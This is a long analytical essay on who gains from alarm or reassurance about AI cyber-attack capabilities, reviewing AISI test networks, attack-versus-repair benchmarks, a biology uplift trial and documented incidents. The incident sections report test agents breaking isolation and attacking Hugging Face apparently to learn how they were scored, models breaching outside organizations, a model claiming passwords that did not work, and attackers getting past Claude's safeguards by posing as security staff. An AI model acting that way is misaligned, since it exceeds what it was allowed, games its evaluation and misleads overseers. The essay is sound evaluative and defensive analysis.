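In the summer of 2026, American technology companies disagreed over whether Washington should restrict Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their models closed, asked for restrictions on national security grounds. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared this would lock in the two companies' market position, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarizes a New York Times report. They argued that open models speed up innovation and cyber defense. Both sides warned of a danger to the public and stood to earn more if officials believed them.

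### Who gains from alarm

A developer that charges for its models gains when the government restricts free ones. It can also gain from calling its own product dangerous, because a dangerous model sounds powerful. In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram compares such a company to a boy who cries wolf while selling investors a share in the wolf.

Intelligence agencies may gain access and authority. In late June the agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that defenders had only months before adversaries caught up, according to a ProPublica report on the technology blog Techdirt. The NSA's director decides which models Trump's June order covers. The agency both breaks into foreign networks and protects American ones, and early access to such models is useful for either task. People also move between the agencies and the companies. Vinh Nguyen,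 formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, now advises Anthropic.

The case against safety groups is weaker. In October 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, complained of an "AI safety industrial complex" that was using California to impose laws on the whole country (Nolan, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, 2025). Safety nonprofits, like charities in general, need donors, and donors prefer problems that look urgent. Krishnan also had a policy to defend, because he had helped write the administration's AI Action Plan.

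### A threat ranking and a product to match

Security companies sell protection, so they have an interest in alarm. On 2 September 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen published its Cyber Weapon Index, which ranks 18 American and Chinese models by their ability to attack. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) explains that the score averages how well a model finds flaws in software without seeing the source code and how far it gets when it tries to take over a company network by itself. Claude Mythos scored 74 and 86, an average of 80. It was the only model to take over the network without a stolen password.

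The report calls for faster "counter-AI" defense, and in the press release for the index, Booz Allen (2026) introduced Guile, a counter-AI product that misleads automated attackers about what they are seeing. The company said such methods had reduced attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests, but the release does not give the number of attempts. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* points out that nobody has independently verified the figure.

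Readers can only partly separate the report's policy proposals from the sales pitch, contrary to The Next Web's view. The report proposes binding deadlines for operators of critical infrastructure to prove they are ready for AI attacks. The deadlines could be good policy, but many operators would have to buy new defenses to meet them.

The index is more credible than an ordinary advertisement because Booz Allen scored the models from network logs rather than the models' self-reports, and because it published a result that undermines its own ranking. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13 points, but it rivaled Mythos once the company connected it to software that supplied hacking tools and kept it on task. This result hurts the ranking more than it hurts Booz Allen's sales case, since it means more attackers could be dangerous.

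A security company has little reason to say that attack is unstoppable, because nobody would buy a defense that cannot work. It gains most from saying that attackers have an advantage now and that its product can remove that advantage.

### Who gains from reassurance

In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted an industry letter asking lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", according to The News' *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open source AI models*. Nvidia publishes open models and sells chips to companies that run them. Fox Business' *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* lists other signatories, including Meta and Mistral, which have published open-weight models; Hugging Face, which hosts them; and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

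A company's products do not always predict its position. Google and OpenAI signed within days, although both mostly offer closed models, as Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, but Microsoft did, although it was using Mythos Preview as one of Anthropic's chosen partners.

Officials who oppose regulation have a reason to doubt any danger that would justify it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's chief AI adviser, argued in 2025 that a patchwork of state laws could make the United States lose its race with China. That position would be harder to defend if AI attack were a grave and immediate danger.

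Some security companies also gain from reassurance. AISLE sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, so it would be bad for its business if a competitor had a unique model. After the Mythos announcement, AISLE reported that small, cheap models could recover much of the analysis that Anthropic had presented as remarkable.

### The accusations against Anthropic

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies often want regulation because it can keep out competitors. For example, a license that costs $5 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $5 billion in sales, but half the revenue of a startup with $10 million.

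On 14 October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Sacks was replying to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and blamed the company for state laws he said were damaging startups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* traces the quarrel to SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers to be more transparent and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the law publicly before it passed. Clark answered that he would have preferred a federal standard, and that simple rules with thresholds could protect startups.

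SB 53 is weak evidence of regulatory capture. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so they fall on Anthropic and not on the startups that Sacks wanted to protect. Restricting free Chinese models would be stronger evidence, because it would remove competitors.

The government's secrecy about its voluntary testing framework can also favor large AI companies, even if they never asked for the advantage. In August 2026 the White House described the framework to those companies but did not plan to publish it. Critics warned that Washington might be quietly deciding who gets a head start, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

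In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its model to carry out a large spying campaign with little human help. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the company was "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. He told Senator Chris Murphy, who had called for regulation, that people who wanted regulatory capture were playing him. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports a more specific complaint from security researchers, that Anthropic had left out the technical traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that would let defenders look for the same attack on their own networks. This objection doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. The security firm Volexity had included such traces in its own report on AI-assisted hackers a month earlier.

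The announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 brought more accusations. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that Anthropic had tested an attack on a browser with an important protection turned off, that open-weight models could already do some of the same work, and that the new model was only incrementally better than its predecessors. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote. But he accepted the demonstration as proof that regulation and security needed work.

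The security researcher Bruce Schneier called the fear around the model mostly "marketing hype". LeCun called it "BS from self-delusion", according to Telecomlive. This differs from his November accusation of a deliberate strategy, because people who have deluded themselves believe what they are saying.

### How good the replies are

Anthropic's defenders can point to outside evaluators who found real gains, especially in building exploits. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, by a writer with a background in security testing, reviews the skeptics' arguments and concludes that Mythos is probably much better than its rivals at finding and exploiting unknown flaws but not much better at hacking in general.

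A private conversation at Microsoft also supports Anthropic. In mid-May an engineer asked at an internal meeting whether Mythos had lived up to the hype, and a manager said "Yes", according to a recording that ProPublica viewed. A slide showed that in April the model had found 90 critical flaws in SharePoint, one of Microsoft's main products. This is better evidence than praise in a press release, because it was said in private and Microsoft had no obvious reason to want customers to hear it.

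Many of the skeptics relied on AISLE's test, which was much easier than the task Anthropic gave its model. AISLE showed the cheaper models the relevant code and, for one flaw, told them what kind of error to consider. The review of the skeptics' arguments also notes AISLE's commercial interest and says Schneier apparently advises the company, judging by LinkedIn. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, listed AISLE's test and a post by the head of Hugging Face as separate findings, but a reader pointed out that the post described AISLE's test.

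Another reply is that withholding a product costs money, which is true, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how much the company gave up. The model was considerably more expensive to run than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which might have limited its sales, and the restricted release still gave some of the world's richest companies access to it.

Raising alarm later hurt Anthropic in a way it probably did not intend. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that users might be able to get around the safeguards on Anthropic's new models. In *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence*, Uren (2026) advised the company to stop talking about how dangerous its models are. Harm that a speaker did not expect is weak evidence of whether the original warning was sincere. Anthropic's warnings after June are more credible in this respect, because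 by then the company knew that such warnings could hurt it.

The accusers have interests too. LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs, an open-source company that raised €1 billion, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). But he also condemned the export controls on Anthropic's models, which suggests that he objects to restrictions in general, not only to those that help a rival. Anthropic's defenders are no more neutral. The investor Reid Hoffman's firm had already invested in Anthropic when he called it "one of the good guys" in 2025.

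### Bootleggers and Baptists

Sincere and self-interested people often support the same rule. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups that supported American bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason for the law, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping it.

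A ban on powerful open-weight models could attract a similar coalition. A researcher who fears a pandemic would support it to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists, and a closed-model company would lose its cheapest competitors. Opponents of a ban form the same kind of coalition. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that restrictions threaten innovation and liberty, an argument that also suits companies that sell chips.

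Sincere and self-interested supporters tend to want different versions of a rule. The Baptist would also welcome the police shutting down the bootlegger. Likewise, someone mainly worried about attacks should accept strict outside inspection of closed models, while someone who wants protection from competition will prefer a rule that applies only to rivals. Anthropic's support for SB 53, which binds Anthropic, therefore counts slightly in its favor.

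### How much an interest should change belief

An interest makes a warning less informative because the speaker might have given it anyway. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model gives attackers a large advantage. Let t be the chance that a speaker raises the alarm if this is true, and f the chance that the speaker raises it if it is false. After hearing the alarm, the legislator should believe the claim with probability

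0.3t / (0.3t + 0.7f).

| Speaker | Raises the alarm if it is true | Raises the alarm if it is false | Belief after an alarm | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| Gains from alarm | 95% | 80% | 34% | 10% |
| Pays a price to raise the alarm | 60% | 10% | 72% | 16% |

The interested speaker's alarm raises the legislator's belief in the danger only from 30% to 34%. Newport recommends discounting AI companies' claims almost entirely until someone verifies them, but even a complete discount would leave the legislator at 30%. To treat the alarm as evidence against the danger, the legislator would have to think the company was more likely to raise it when the danger wasn't real than when it was.

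The same reasoning applies to people who gain when the public stays calm. Suppose a company gives reassurance 95% of the time when there is no danger and 80% of the time when there is. Its reassurance lowers a listener's estimate of the probability of danger only from 30% to 27%. But if the company admits the danger, the estimate rises to 63%, the same as after a neutral speaker's alarm.

Repeating a claim adds no support for it unless the speakers have separate evidence. If two neutral speakers investigated independently, their agreement would raise belief in the claim to 87%. If the second speaker has only read the first, belief should stay at 63%, the level after the first speaker alone. Readers who see several skeptics cite AISLE's test should therefore count it once.

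Estimating how often a speaker raises false alarms is difficult, though a track record helps. In 2024 Anthropic's security chief had to retreat from a claim that the company's Opus model could identify complex flaws, after an outside researcher showed that the model appeared to have invented both a flaw and its repair. This is a reason for caution, but one case cannot establish how often the speaker raises false alarms.

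It can also be hard to tell how much a speaker gives up by issuing a warning. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His resignation makes his sincerity more likely. But he had worked there for only four months, and he gained a large audience when his warning received 142 million views. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that developers work with new models weeks before the public sees them. The people with the most to gain from a warning are therefore sometimes the only ones able to give it.

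### What would make a warning checkable

Outsiders would not have to guess at motives if they could check the claim. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie call for independent audits, mandatory disclosure of overall performance figures, and paid access for academic researchers. Testers should choose at least some of the targets, and the developer should not be able to stop them from publishing a disappointing result. Success rates can be made public while unrepaired flaws stay secret. The government's classified tests of cyber abilities do not meet this standard.

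A developer should also publish how often its model raises false alarms. Schneier and Lie note that Anthropic's contractors agreed with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, but that this did not show how many of its unfiltered reports were mistaken. The security writer Davi Ottenheimer, a hostile critic, sets out figures that Anthropic gave later. The model had reported 23,019 possible flaws. People had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed about 1,590 (90.6%).

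That is a good rate, but it covers fewer than 8% of the reports. Checkers also focused on flaws that the model rated as serious, so the checked reports may not be typical. If only 30% of the unchecked reports were real, the overall rate would be about 35%. Checking a random sample of a few hundred reports would give a fairly reliable estimate. Testers should also give the model code whose flaws are already fixed, because some models report convincing flaws in correct code.

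Speakers should say in advance what would make them withdraw the claim. A company that restricts a model could promise to lift the restriction if independent testers find that public models do equally well on flaws nobody has seen before. Booz Allen gave a date, expecting most of the 18 models to reach Mythos's level within six months, or by about March 2027, but did not say what it would retract if they fail to. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* treats the gains as real but would reconsider if more open-source projects scanned their code with Mythos and found almost nothing. Skeptics should do the same. Someone who calls the danger marketing could name the number of confirmed serious flaws that would change their mind.

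## Controlled tests of AI attack and defense

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs independent tests that outsiders can use to check AI developers' warnings. It builds simulated company networks and instructs AI models to take them over without human help.

One of these networks, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

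Ten attempts are too few to show small differences between models. Two models that each had a 45% chance of finishing would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. Results on a second network, Cooling Tower, are better evidence that the later version of Mythos Preview had improved. It finished that network in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never finished it.

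The Last Ones, a test network, had no security staff or defensive software, and models were not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The designers had also built in a route to full control, and each model started with access to the network. For these reasons, AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network.

Skeptics quoted by Epoch AI point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release caused no catastrophe. This counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but the public version has safeguards, so its release did not give everyone the abilities that testers measure with the safeguards off.

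### A network with stronger defenses

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the American security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network followed many recommended practices, and its builders did not plant a way in for attackers.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

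This is much stronger evidence than The Last Ones that AI can defeat good defenses, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several limits:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to signs of an intruder.
- A setup error let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords.
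- One of the standard Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The network used no cloud services, which most organizations now rely on, and had no real users or old equipment.

Some of the test's conditions made the attack easier, but the lack of old equipment probably made it harder. The NCSC said Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He also said the test did not prove that AI could reliably defeat any well-defended organization, or that it could evade a capable security team.

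A security team could make a large difference because the attacks took hours. Suppose a team has a 10% chance each hour of noticing and stopping the intruder. An attack lasting 42.6 hours would then escape detection about 1% of the time, one lasting 15.4 hours about 20%, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, at 5.3 hours, about 57%. The 10% figure is hypothetical, and a model trying to stay hidden might work differently. But the example shows that faster models can escape a security team more often even if they are no better at getting past the other defenses.

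The $168 is also only part of an attacker's cost, since it covers using the model but not obtaining it without its safeguards or gaining access to a real network. AISI has not published what it would cost to close the routes that the models found. The result would look very different if an engineer could close them in an afternoon than if the company had to replace its whole network. AISI could find out by repairing the weaknesses, recording the cost and running the same models again. It plans to strengthen the network's internal barriers and test the models from both outside and inside, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

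### How fast attack scores are rising

AISI also gives models shorter tasks that each test a narrow set of skills. It measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, and calculates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for the best models. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The length would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, but AISI could not tell whether their results marked a new trend.

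These estimates are uncertain, partly because the tests are becoming too easy for the models. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It also kept each model's computing budget low so that it could compare models over time, so the results understate what the newest ones can do. The trend before Mythos Preview does not depend on any single model, since leaving any one out still gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

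### Attack and repair on the same software

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, so a rising attack score alone cannot show whether the balance is shifting toward offense or defense. A useful test has to measure both attack and repair.

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 209 publicly known software flaws and asked them to both exploit and repair each one.

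| Model | Flaws exploited | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 40 more flaws than the older GPT-5.3-Codex but repaired only three more. On these flaws, GPT-5.5 was better at attack than repair, and it could exploit at least 23 that it could not repair. GPT-5.3-Codex repaired more than it exploited, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Attack scores alone don't measure repair, so they would have been the same if GPT-5.5 had repaired all 209 flaws.

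Models may have seen the repairs for public flaws during training, so Heldt and colleagues also tested them in five software environments with no public solutions. Repair scored higher than attack in two environments. Attack scored higher in the other three, and in two of those the average repair score was zero. The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.60 on attack and 0.22 on repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13 and 0.23. These scores are good evidence that whether attack or repair leads depends on the software and the model. They don't reliably show which leads overall, because the researchers chose software they knew well and scored attack and repair by different criteria.

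*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) priced its tasks using the rewards, from $10 to $30,485, that companies had paid for 40 flaws in 25 software systems. Given a description of each flaw, an OpenAI coding agent running the o3 model could repair 90% of them, worth $14,152 in rewards. With similar help, it could exploit 47.5%. Without being told what to look for, it found only 12.5%, worth $3,720.

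The models in that test are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of the balance between attack and defense in late 2026. The prices are also a rough guide to what is at stake, because they are the rewards companies pay honest people for reporting flaws. A hospital that loses its patient records might lose far more than the reward, and a criminal might earn more or less than that amount.

### What counts as a repair

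A repair is harder to test than an attack, because it can pass one test and still leave the software unsafe. In a separate experiment by Heldt and colleagues, another exploit succeeded in 92 of the 524 cases (about 18%) in which a defender had stopped the first. Many of the cases came from the same sessions, so this is not a reliable estimate of how often AI repairs fail in general.

An older benchmark shows how easily repair scores can mislead. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of 300 repair tasks, with a budget of $5 per task. But the flaws were public, so the model may have remembered the developers' repairs. The benchmark also tested each repair against only one exploit, so a repair could pass even if it only hid the symptom or broke something that legitimate users need.

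Defenders also have to find flaws before they can repair them. From 2023 to 2025 DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched software for planted flaws and tried to repair them. In the final, the teams' systems found 54 and repaired 43. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) sets newer systems a similar task with 250 programs, without telling them what kind of weakness a program has, where it is or how many places need repair. A repair passes only if it blocks the exploit and the program still works.

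This is closer to a defender's real job, since an attacker may need only one flaw. If a program has five flaws and a system has a 90% chance of repairing each, the system will repair all five only 59% of the time. But the challenge and CWE-bench measure only defense, so neither can show which side is ahead.

In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several leading AI models to check a test copy of their own research platform for security problems. AISI reports that they found and fixed several real ones, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. The exercise shows that the models can be useful to a skilled team, but nobody measured how many problems the staff would have found without them.

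### AISLE's test of small models

AISLE showed the small open-weight models in its test where to look, while Anthropic gave Mythos Preview far more code to search. AISLE's test therefore does not establish that the small models could do Mythos Preview's work from start to finish. If they could, restricting Mythos Preview would achieve little.

Suppose a program has 10,000 pieces of code and one contains a serious flaw. A small model recognizes that flaw 90% of the time, but also reports a flaw in 5% of the sound pieces. The model will seem excellent to someone who shows it only the flawed piece, but running it on the whole program will produce about 500 false alarms and, probably, one correct report.

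In BountyBench, the OpenAI agent exploited nearly four times as many flaws when it received a description as it found on its own. Knowing where to look clearly saves a great deal of work, though the two tasks also differ in other ways.

AISLE's supporters can reply that other software could do part of that work. A program could feed the code to a cheap model one piece at a time, then test each report automatically and discard the false alarms. Booz Allen found that Claude Sonnet 5 rivaled Mythos once Sonnet had better supporting software, which makes this plausible, but AISLE's test did not demonstrate it. Mythos Preview had also made its clearest advance in building working exploits, which is harder than recognizing flaws.

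### How far open-weight models lag

Tests that give open-weight models the whole task provide better evidence of how long restriction can work. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

The lower figure comes from the narrow tasks, where GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February. The higher figure comes from the simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI has few simulated networks, so it considers that result weaker evidence. It also warns against using the comparison to predict how quickly open-weight models will match the larger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

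In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). An open-weight developer had therefore repeated Mythos Preview's achievement within about four months, though less reliably. By then the best closed models were finishing it in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts.

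Kimi K3 was much further behind at building exploits. In a test with 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run whatever code it chose, the most severe outcome. The most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws. This is more direct evidence than AISLE's that Mythos Preview's abilities were not yet widely available that summer.

The lag before open-weight models catch up limits how much time a developer can gain by restricting a model. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put a comparable open-weight model between January and April 2027. An organization that installs security patches every three months would have only one or two chances to do so in that time. The NCSC expects a comparable open-weight model during 2027.

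The delay from restriction could be shorter than this if someone stole the model or a rival released an equally capable closed model with weak safeguards. It could be longer if open-weight developers held back their most capable models, as some Chinese companies began to do in the autumn. Once a capable model is public, price is unlikely to stop many attackers. AISI estimated that one full-length attempt on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese models, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6.

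### Novices in a biology laboratory

A biological test has to include people doing hands-on work, whereas a software test can include the whole attack. In the summer of 2025, researchers ran a randomized trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on safe tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet.

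Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. This is evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models let almost any novice do such work. But a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the success rate less than a third of the time, so it cannot rule out a smaller but still dangerous effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, though those differences could be due to chance.

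AI developers had been more cautious about models from the same period. In May 2025 Anthropic put its Opus 4 model under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence of such a danger. The trial does not show that these decisions were wrong, because both companies were responding to a risk they could not rule out.

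Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports a result that seems to conflict with this one. AISI found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write workable instructions for recreating a virus as people who had only the internet. The two findings could both be true, because a person can have correct instructions and still contaminate a sample or fail to notice that something has gone wrong. The ratio also doesn't show the starting rate, and a rise from 2% to 10% is very different from a rise from 18% to 90%.

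But AISI also reported that novices had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. Completing a whole sequence of tasks is harder than completing one. Someone with a 60% chance of completing each of five independent steps would complete all five only about 8% of the time. Raising the chance to 80% for each step would raise overall success to about 33%, so moderately better AI advice could matter a great deal.

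The trial used models that are now more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about what a novice could do with the models of late 2026. Repeating it with current models and several hundred more people would help, but it would still measure only the attacker's side. To learn about the balance between attack and defense in biology, researchers would also have to test defenders, for instance by measuring how much sooner a hospital laboratory with AI help identifies an unfamiliar infection.

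## Attacks and defenses observed in the world

AISI's simulated networks had nobody watching for intruders. Many real organizations have security staff, so actual attacks can provide evidence that the tests cannot. But the record is short, because most of the well-documented attacks in which AI did much of the work happened after the summer of 2025. Most of the information about them also comes from companies that sell AI or security.

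### Attackers who misused a closed model

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered a group using its Claude model to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and building an exploit, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack.

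Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. The attackers mostly used standard open-source tools and at times sent several requests a second, which a well-monitored network has a good chance of detecting. But Anthropic did not identify the flaws the attackers exploited, so outsiders cannot tell whether installing security patches promptly would have kept them out.

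The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for security firms, so they could misuse the model even though it was closed. Keeping it closed did let Anthropic notice the misuse and ban the accounts, which the developer of an open-weight model usually cannot do.

In February 2026 the company Gambit Security said that a hacker had used Claude to steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government bodies, including taxpayer and voter records. Anthropic confirmed the misuse and banned the accounts. But the electoral institute and the state of Jalisco, which Gambit had named among the victims, denied any breach of their systems. The use of Claude is therefore better established than the extent of the theft. Gambit counted at least 20 exploited flaws, and patching would have closed any that already had a fix.

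Ordinary defenses clearly mattered in another case that month. Amazon reported that a criminal group with limited skills had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls, devices that control access to a network. The group exploited weak passwords and exposed login pages, and tended to move on when a target was better protected. Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices* concludes that AI made such attacks more efficient but did not replace technical skill. It recommends patching and requiring a second proof of identity at login.

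### AI agents that attacked outside companies during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cyber abilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

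Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. AISI had similar but less serious problems. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, researchers found 19 cases in 10 test runs in which agents took unsanctioned actions involving real people or organizations. The worst was a failed attempt to tamper with an open-source project, and the researchers found no evidence of real-world harm.

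Better isolation, an ordinary precaution, should have stopped these attacks before they reached anyone outside. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* recommends restricting agents' access to the open internet and notes that human review and good security practice limited the damage in AISI's case. The companies and institute involved made these mistakes despite employing some of the world's leading AI experts, so other organizations will probably make similar ones.

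### The attacks in 14 countries

In July 2026 a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a program for testing an organization's security. The user sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps using whichever language model the user has connected. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October because criminals and spies were using it, but copies still circulate.

On 17 October a group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China began using ARTEX, mostly with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the group attacked more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecom providers and American defense companies.

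CrowdStrike has given two different figures for how many attacks succeeded. In its report, it confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organizations, fewer than 5% of the targets. But according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), it told CyberScoop that they had compromised about 140, or 70%. The larger figure includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. If that figure is right, most targets failed to keep the attackers out, but if only the confirmed cases are counted, most may have succeeded.

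At least some of the attacks succeeded because of neglect. The attackers got into a Greek government body with keys from a 2022 file. The organization had probably not changed the keys since then. Changing them would have closed that route, though the agents tried other routes when one failed. In another case, the operator told the agents to look for Windows computers without CrowdStrike's monitoring software. This suggests the software was an obstacle, although CrowdStrike has an interest in saying so.

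iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* quotes a Google researcher, Rohit Nambiar, as saying there is no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking. Google's security company, Mandiant, found that attackers still depended on stolen passwords and unpatched systems.

Other groups also used ARTEX. One that Microsoft links to China broke into a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise and tried to reach more than 2,250 of its customers. The security company Huntress found that the group had compromised at least 162 of them, or about 7%, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). Some accounts of the FBI's alert describe all 2,250 customers as breached, but NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) describes the figure as a count of attempted sign-ins.

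In South Korea, police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organizations. The attackers had stolen about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. In November, hackers took data from a system that several American intelligence agencies used to analyze public information. According to TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data*, officials said the hackers had not reached classified information.

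### Speed against stealth

AI gave these attackers speed more than new methods. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said a person at a keyboard typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. In one attack, an agent took five minutes to go from searching public code for passwords to taking data, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

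The same speed makes the attacks easier to notice. One group's attempts to guess passwords produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins. Britain's NCSC wrote that such tools "trade stealth for speed", but warned that future versions may be harder to detect.

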